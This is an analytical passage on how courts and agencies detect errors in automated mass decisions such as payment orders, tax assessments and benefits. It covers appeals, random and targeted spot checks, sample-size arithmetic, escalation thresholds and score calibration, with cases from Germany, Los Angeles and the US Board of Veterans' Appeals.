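People who appeal also differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to whether the decision was wrong. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined appeals against property-tax assessments from 2021 to 2024. Owners of more valuable homes were more likely to appeal and gained more. Owners could also go directly to a second body, the Board of Review, which lowered the assessments of about 4% of the properties whose owners had not appealed to the assessor. Counting only appeals to the assessor would have missed these corrections. Appeals barely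 changed how fairly the system as a whole treated cheap and expensive homes, so a biased sample doesn't always do much harm, though nobody could have known that from the appeals alone.

Appeals can still disprove a claim of accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes this argument about online platforms that remove posts automatically. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and claims that 99% of the removals were right. If the claim is true, the platform made at most about 10,000 mistakes. If it then rightly reverses 15,000 removals on appeal, the claim is false, even if the people who appealed were not typical. If it reverses only 2,000, the claim may be true, or most of the users whose posts were wrongly removed may not have appealed.

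The same logic would work for payment orders if the appeals body is reliable. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends having reviewers who don't know the outcome recheck a sample of successful appeals to see how many should have failed. It also warns that this test can fail unnoticed if everyone misreads the rule in the same way. For example, some Australian tribunal members accepted income averaging, so the false debts they upheld would have counted as correct.

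### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it costs | Whom it protects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without reasons (German payment orders) | Almost nothing for the debtor; the creditor has to sue, even over a valid debt | People who read the order and doubt the claim | People who never see it or wrongly believe they owe the money |
| Appeal with reasons and a fee (cancelling a default decision in British Columbia) | A fee, paperwork and a tribunal member's time | People who can explain their silence and their defence | People who can't, or who learn of the decision too late |
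| Opt-in beforehand (the AAA's AI Arbitrator) | The claimant needs another route if the other side doesn't agree | People who stay silent, because the procedure never starts | People who agree and then get a wrong award |
| Merits review of unopposed claims (Los Angeles) | Staff time for every file | People who stay silent, if the papers reveal the defect | People whose creditor has flawless papers for a debt they have already paid |

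Germany has made objecting very easy. Debtors can even object in person to a court clerk, according to FIM-Portal's *Widerspruch gegen einen Mahnbescheid einlegen*. According to the European e-Justice Portal, an objection that misses the two-week deadline still counts if the court hasn't yet issued the enforcement order. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Frage der Notwendigkeit der Einführung eines neuen Straftatbestandes* (1980) listed measures to encourage debtors who might otherwise stay silent to resist unjustified claims. One was to hold any trial at the court where the debtor lives, so Jonas would not have to travel from Cologne to Stuttgart to contest his gym's claim.

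This openness also lets people who owe the money object to gain time. Requiring reasons and a fee discourages them, but it also discourages people who have a good defence and can't explain it or afford the fee. For small debts, protecting the second group matters more, because a creditor with a valid claim can still sue, while someone who gives up a good defence may lose wages.

An opt-in requirement doesn't catch errors. It keeps someone who doesn't respond out of one procedure, but the creditor can usually go to court instead and win by default.

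Only a merits review checks for errors in cases where the defendant stays silent. In the example, if wronged defendants answer no more often than others, 1,128 bad claims go unopposed. Reviewers as thorough as the law students in the Los Angeles experiment would find about 820 of these without AI and 920 with it, far more than the 72 that defendants contest. This estimate is very rough because it rests on 11 reviews per group, and the court's own hurried staff did much worse than the students. Students with AI also wrongly rejected about 9% of sound claims, so around 2,400 creditors would have to correct or defend good paperwork.

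There is some evidence from real cases that checks of this kind protect defendants who don't respond. The Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California* reports that after the state's documentation law took effect, debt buyers won fewer default judgments relative to original lenders, at least at first, even though no more defendants responded than before.

A court needs both a merits review and an easy way to object, because they catch different mistakes. If a creditor's file wrongly lists a debt as unpaid, only the defendant knows that she has already paid it. A reviewer can notice that a sale between two debt buyers lacks a signature, which the defendant is unlikely to spot.

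### When one appeal could correct every case

A single successful appeal can expose many more errors when decisions are automated. Suppose a program charges 300 debtors the same unlawful fee, and each has a 1% chance of appealing and winning. The chance that at least one of them wins is 95%, and that one ruling would be enough to identify the other 299 cases. If clerks had instead made 300 unrelated mistakes, appeals at the same success rate would correct about three.

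This works only if someone has a duty to act on the ruling for people who didn't appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies how challenges to algorithmic decisions fail, and includes challenges that succeed but lead to no correction, as when a bureau admits an error but doesn't update its record. In Robodebt, people who won had their own debts corrected, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. An appeals body therefore has to report the cause of each error, and the court or agency has to find and correct every case with the same cause without waiting for a request.

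Searching decided cases for an error requires records of which rule or software version decided each one. Caputo proposes documentation for government AI that would include version histories, and one evaluation of a system could cover many decisions. If a language model makes an error only some of the time, the records would identify which cases to check, but someone would still have to recheck them.

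Changing a whole system has often taken organised pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) surveys challenges to automated systems, including a lawsuit by legal aid groups and benefit recipients in Arkansas over a scoring tool that sharply cut home care. A 2017 settlement in another case required a state to replace its tool and improve appeal rights. But Jordan was still using an automated ranking for cash assistance in 2024, despite calls for reform. Someone with a €400 debt is unlikely to have a legal aid group's help, so the duty to correct similar cases should not depend on it.

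Courts also need the legal power to reopen final orders. If one debtor proved that a gym's cancellation fee was unlawful, the court in Stuttgart could probably find the gym's other payment orders in its database quickly. But most would already be final, and without a new law the court would probably have to wait for each debtor to come forward.

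## Spot checks and escalation thresholds

Courts can also look for wrong orders without waiting for a complaint, by spot-checking finished decisions or by escalating doubtful cases to a human before the order goes out. Both take staff time, so a court has to choose how many cases a human reads, and which ones. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) consider error rates intolerably high in American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that constitutional due process must cover how courts ensure accuracy across all their cases, as well as the procedural rights that only some litigants can use.

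### How many orders to check

Suppose a share *e* of a court's orders is wrong, and the court draws *n* orders at random. Each one is sound with a probability of 1 − e, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − e)^n. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore:

1 − (1 − e)^n

If 4% of orders are wrong, as in the Los Angeles audit, the court needs to sample 74 orders for a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong one, because 0.96^74 is just under 0.05. If 1% are wrong, it needs to sample 299. Dividing three by the error rate gives almost the same answers, 75 and 300.

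The number of files a court needs to check hardly depends on its caseload. A sample of 299 is about as informative for Germany, with its millions of payment orders, as for Los Angeles, with up to 30,000 requests a year. At 14 minutes per file, the pace of the Los Angeles audit, checking 299 files would take about 70 hours.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong order. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, unaided students caught 73% of the most serious defects. At that rate, a court would need to check 102 orders instead of 74. The reviewer also needs evidence, and the court's file on the payment order against Jonas contains neither the contract nor his side. A spot check would have to begin by asking the gym for the contract and writing to Jonas for his account.

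Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. If a court checks 299 orders and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes in a million orders. To measure a 4% error rate to within plus or minus one percentage point, the court would have to check nearly 1,500 orders.

### Random and targeted samples

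In December 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider systems for checking their own decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), by three researchers whose report prompted the recommendation, lists its suggested methods for choosing which cases to check. An agency can draw cases at random, draw a set number from each group, target cases with particular features, or review every case.

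Suppose a court issues 30,000 orders, 1,200 of them wrong, and half of the wrong ones are among 3,000 orders on debts that creditors have resold several times. If staff review 300 of those 3,000 at random, they will find about 60 errors, compared with about 12 if they draw the 300 from all the court's orders.

Targeting finds five times as many errors for the same work, but a court that checked only resold debts would miss the other 600 mistakes and couldn't test its belief that resold debts are the main problem. A random sample provides that test and an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. Random checks are also harder to evade than targeted ones, which a creditor can avoid by learning which features trigger a review and changing its paperwork.

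Laqueur and Copus propose more sophisticated targeting. A statistical model predicts how a court would normally decide each case, and humans review the decisions that differ most from the prediction. This could expose a judge who was careless or in an unusual mood. It would help little in Los Angeles, where the court granted even the defective requests in the audit's sample. A model trained on those rulings would predict "granted" every time, so no ruling would differ from the prediction.

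### Sampling by rule and by claimant

A random sample of all a court's orders can easily miss a fault that one company or one line of code repeats. Suppose a company obtains 1,000 of a court's 100,000 orders and adds an unlawful €40 fee to each. The fee appears in 1% of the court's orders, so a random sample of 74 has a 52% chance of including at least one of them. If the court samples that company's orders separately, it needs to check only one, because they all contain the fee.

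If the fee appears in only half of the company's orders, for example those with instalment plans, checking five files gives a 97% chance of finding it. For a court with 60 bulk claimants, checking five files from each would take about as much work as checking one general sample of 300.

The same method works for software. Staff could check five orders in which the program calculated interest after a part-payment, then five in which it accepted an address as current, and repeat the checks after every update. Five may be far too few for a language model, because its errors may follow no obvious pattern. If it misreads one contract in 25 at random, the court must check 74 files for that task alone to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

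Small samples also often miss a claimant's scattered mistakes. If 4% of a company's orders are wrong for unrelated reasons, a sample of five files has only an 18% chance of including a wrong order, so the court still needs a general random sample. When it combines the samples to estimate its overall error rate, it must weight each by the number of orders it represents, or a company with 100 orders will count as much as one with 10,000.

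### Spot checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random selection doesn't help if the review itself is weak. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals of benefits decisions. Its roughly 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure the accuracy of its decisions and reduce the number that the courts sent back. A team of experienced staff attorneys read the judge's draft decision in a random 5% of cases before it went out. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct it.

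The attorneys read drafts chosen at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases were otherwise alike. If the reviews worked, courts should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) tested this on more than 500,000 cases and found that the reviewed cases fared no better than the others. A companion paper, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and likewise found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts sent cases back.

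For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Appealed decisions are probably weaker than average, so the comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is stronger evidence than this figure.

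The reviews failed partly because the team used an extremely lenient definition of error. The Board had a reason to keep it lenient, because its performance figures affected its funding. Suppose the attorneys object to seven of every 100 drafts, so the Board reports 93% accuracy. If they applied the court's standard and objected to 30, the decisions would improve, but the Board would have to report 70%. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. David Ames, one of the researchers, who had run the review office, told Stanford News that its talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

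*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, suggests that much of this has continued. The Board checked about 300 randomly chosen drafts a month. Its attorneys looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree before one counted. In the 2022 fiscal year they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just under the Board's target of 92%. Over three years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

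The Board replied that the court rarely reverses its decisions outright and mostly objects to how the Board explains them, which is subjective. This is reasonable, since a veteran may lose again after the Board writes better reasons. But many cases go back because both sides agree to it, and court officials told GAO that in these cases the department generally admits it made a factual or legal error.

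GAO also found that one official calculated the accuracy rate without anyone checking the result, and that the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years examined. Judges may ignore the attorneys' corrections, and the Board doesn't record whether they do, so it can't tell whether the current reviews improve decisions any more than the earlier ones did.

### Germany's rule for automated tax assessments

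For years, German tax offices have used software to sort income tax returns. The program looks for signs of risk, such as a new source of income or a figure very different from last year's. If it finds none, it can issue the tax assessment without an official reading the return.

Since 2017, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has set minimum conditions for such systems:

- they must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively;
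- officials must review the cases that the system flags;
- officials must be able to pick out other cases for a comprehensive review;
- the authorities must regularly test whether the system achieves its aims.

The law requires both random and targeted checks. Tax offices must keep the details secret if publishing them could endanger correct taxation, for instance by showing people what to leave out.

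Some evidence suggests that the risk flags help. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020), the state's court of audit, examined returns with rental income. The software could check only seven properties per taxpayer, and the auditors found clearly more errors where officials had to work without it. They concluded that the system basically works. Part of the difference may arise because landlords with more than seven properties also file more complicated returns.

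The random checks have gone less well. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) examined 488 randomly selected assessments that tax officials in that state had already handled. It found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. The defects included failures to investigate as well as wrong results, so presumably fewer than 60% of the tax bills were wrong. The offices had charged about €175,000 too little, or roughly €360 per assessment examined.

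The officials checked the randomly selected cases no more thoroughly than others. They tried to establish the facts in only one case in five, and skipped simple checks, such as verifying the distance between home and work, even when the taxpayer's figures looked doubtful. The auditors found similar problems in Bavaria and Berlin.

Rhineland-Palatinate makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year and selected 3% of them at random for review, later 2%, or about 26,000. That sample was large enough, but the reviews were superficial, and a few hundred thorough ones would have revealed more about the error rate. The shallow reviews also damaged the risk system, because the working groups that adjust its rules for the whole country rely mostly on the random cases. If an official overlooks an inflated deduction, the case counts as evidence that such deductions need no flag.

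The state tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them to review random selections properly, and that they were now correcting more returns. The auditors wanted firmer instructions. They said officials should demand the necessary documents and record their reasoning, and should not ignore errors because they are small or keep accepting figures merely because they look plausible.

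Bavaria's auditors had similar complaints, and the state considered special teams to check the quality of randomly selected cases. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the finance ministry rejected the idea because there was no evidence from other states that such teams helped. The auditors pointed out that only one state had them, so there was little evidence available. The ministry chose training instead, and the auditors accepted this, though their follow-up doesn't give a new error rate.

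In both countries, outsiders exposed the weak reviews by looking at cases the agency had already checked. A court could arrange such checks in advance. If its staff review 300 orders, an independent lawyer could repeat 50 of the reviews without seeing the staff's results.

### When a case should go to a human

Suppose a program has prepared an order against Marta for €800 and a human review would cost the court *c*. The review helps her only if the order is wrong (probability *p*) and the reviewer corrects it (probability *d*). It then saves her the loss *L*. On average, the review is worth p × d × L, so the court should send the case to a human if:

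p × d × L > c

Suppose a review costs €20, or 20 minutes' work at €60 an hour, and corrects 70% of wrong orders. The threshold is then €20 ÷ (0.7 × €800), or about 3.6%. An order with a 5% chance of being wrong should go to a human because the review saves €28 on average, but an order with a 2% chance should not because the review saves only €11.20.

If 4% of the court's orders are wrong and the court can't tell which ones are risky, it should review them all, since each review saves €22.40 on average. A risk score is useful if it can identify a large group of cases well below the threshold.

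The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Situation | Loss avoided | Chance of correction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's €800 order | €800 | 70% | 3.6% |
| A €100 phone bill | €100 | 70% | 29% |
| Marta also loses €800 in fees and late rent | €1,600 | 70% | 1.8% |
| The reviewer is in a hurry | €800 | 30% | 8.3% |
| One review exposes a €40 fee in 300 orders | €12,000 | 70% | 0.24% |

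If the court counts only the sum in dispute, it will almost never review the smallest claims, even if the debtors are poor and errors are common. It should therefore estimate what a wrong order costs the person, including wages lost while sorting it out. If a fault repeats, the court should count the total loss to everyone affected. Spending €20 to check a single order for an unlawful €40 fee isn't justified unless the chance of error is above 71%, but it is easily justified if the review could correct 300 orders.

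Reviews are less valuable when the reviewer is hurried, so under the formula, fewer cases go to a human. The arithmetic is correct, but reducing human review may be the wrong response. If a checklist would raise the chance of correction from 30% to 70%, the court should introduce it before raising the threshold.

The formula also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. In Los Angeles, unaided students wrongly rejected about 18% of sound claims. Suppose each wrongful rejection costs the creditor €50 in delay and paperwork. Wrongful rejections then add an average of €9 to the cost of reviewing a sound claim, which raises the threshold in Marta's case from 3.6% to about 5.1%.

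Some checks should not depend on a threshold. Where European law requires a court to examine a consumer contract on its own initiative, the court can't skip the examination even if a program estimates only a 2% chance that the contract is unfair.

### Can the court trust the score?

The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the orders with a 2% score are wrong. Suppose a program gives 10,000 orders a score of 2%, but 6% of them are wrong. The group would then contain 600 wrong orders instead of the 200 the court expected. At a threshold of 3.6%, all 10,000 would stay on the automatic track, even though reviewing them would save an average of €33.60 per order.

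A score can rank cases correctly and still be badly calibrated. If the true risks are three times as high as the scores, a court that reviews the top tenth will still pick the riskiest cases, but it will review too few if it used the scores to set that cutoff.

To discover this, the court has to draw a random sample of low-scoring cases and review them in full, because the problem is in the cases it doesn't escalate. If it reviews 149 orders and all are sound, it can be 95% confident that the error rate in that group is below 2%. If the sample contains errors, the court needs to review more cases before it can say how far off the scores are.

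A score that was right last year may also be wrong now because creditors have changed their templates, a new debt buyer has entered the market or the court has updated its model. Calibration must be rechecked after each change, and separately for each large claimant, since a program might overestimate the risk for one company and underestimate it for another while its scores are correct on average.

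### When too many cases reach the reviewers

If a court lowers its threshold without hiring anyone, each case gets less attention. The Los Angeles attorneys have 2,000 hours a year for default requests, which would allow 14 minutes on each of about 8,500 files.

Lowering the escalation threshold without accounting for staffing can let more wrong claims through. Suppose the 8,500 riskiest files contain 800 wrong claims, and attorneys who spend 14 minutes on each file catch 70% of them, or 560. If the court lowers its threshold so that attorneys review 17,000 files containing 1,000 wrong claims, they have only seven minutes for each file. If they then catch 40%, they stop 400. The attorneys review twice as many files but stop 160 fewer wrong claims. These detection rates are invented, and the court would have to measure its own.

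When time is short, the court should rank cases by how much each minute of review is likely to save and review them in that order until time runs out. It should also record which cases it leaves unread. If reviewing the next 1,000 cases would save €35 each for €20 of work, the court has a good argument for hiring another reviewer. It shouldn't issue automatic orders in the unread cases merely because nobody had time for them. Those cases can wait, or the court can ask the creditor for more documents.

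The US Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error before they go out, according to The Regulatory Review. The Regulatory Review suggests that such tools could let agencies examine every decision, where staff could check only a small sample after the fact. But someone still has to review each flag. If a tool checks 100,000 drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it creates nearly 5,000 unnecessary reviews, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags.

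### Categories instead of scores

A court can also escalate whole categories of claims, such as those without a contract, those for debts that creditors have resold more than twice, or those filed in the last month before the time limit. Germany's exclusion of expensive consumer loans from payment orders is a rule of this kind. Categories are easy to explain, and a debtor or creditor can check whether the court applied them correctly. A court can also use them before it has enough data to calibrate a score.

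The threshold formula can help the court choose which categories to escalate. Suppose a spot check finds wrong decisions in 10% of claims without a contract and 1% of claims with one. The first rate is well above the 3.6% threshold and the second is well below it, so the court can send every claim without a contract to a human.

Categories are cruder than scores because they treat a doubtful claim just inside the limit very differently from one just outside it. Creditors can exploit this. If the court reviews every claim above €1,000, a company owed €1,800 may file two claims for €900, so the software has to detect related claims.

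Categories also lose their advantage if nobody defines them properly. German tax offices sort taxpayers into risk classes, partly according to how trustworthy they seem. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) examined 594 tax cases and found that a lack of instructions for assigning the classes endangered equal treatment. Bavaria's auditors recommended that the state stop using the classes until it had shown they were worth the cost. A category such as "no contract in the file" avoids much of this trouble because two clerks will nearly always agree on whether it applies.

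### Automating only one outcome

Another way to limit the harm is to let a model speed up approvals but never refuse anyone. The US Social Security Administration has a fast track for disability claims, in which a predictive model picks out applications that will very likely succeed so that staff can deal with them sooner. Other applications go through the ordinary process. If the model misses a strong application, the applicant waits longer than necessary but keeps the right to a decision. Michigan's MiDAS instead automated decisions against people, and its mistakes left people who had done nothing wrong in debt.

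A fast track can still be unfair. The model may favour people whose doctors keep tidy records, and if staff spend more time on the applications it picks, everyone else may wait longer. The agency can check for this by reviewing a random sample of the applications the model passed over and counting how many were as strong as the ones it picked.

Wrong approvals are hard to find through appeals, because people rarely complain about money they should not have received. In the Rhineland-Palatinate tax audit, for example, the auditors found about €184,000 in tax that the offices had failed to charge and less than €9,000 that they had overcharged. Taxpayers had a reason to report only the overcharges. An agency that automates approvals therefore depends on spot checks even more than one that automates refusals.

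In a debt case, no outcome is harmless to both sides, since granting the claim takes money from the debtor. A fast track for claims that will probably succeed would speed up the orders that most need checking. This is less of a problem for German tax software, which generally accepts the taxpayer's own declaration when it finds no risk, whereas payment-order software accepts what the creditor declared.

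In a debt court, it is safer to let a program return claims than grant them. The program could return every claim that lacks a contract and pass the rest to a human for a decision. The human could still notice a missing contract that the program overlooked, and a creditor whose sound claim was returned by mistake could file again. The court would need to keep the original filing date, or a creditor could lose a valid claim because the time limit expired before the claim was refiled. It would also need to let a creditor reach a human after a second return, in case the software can't read the scan.
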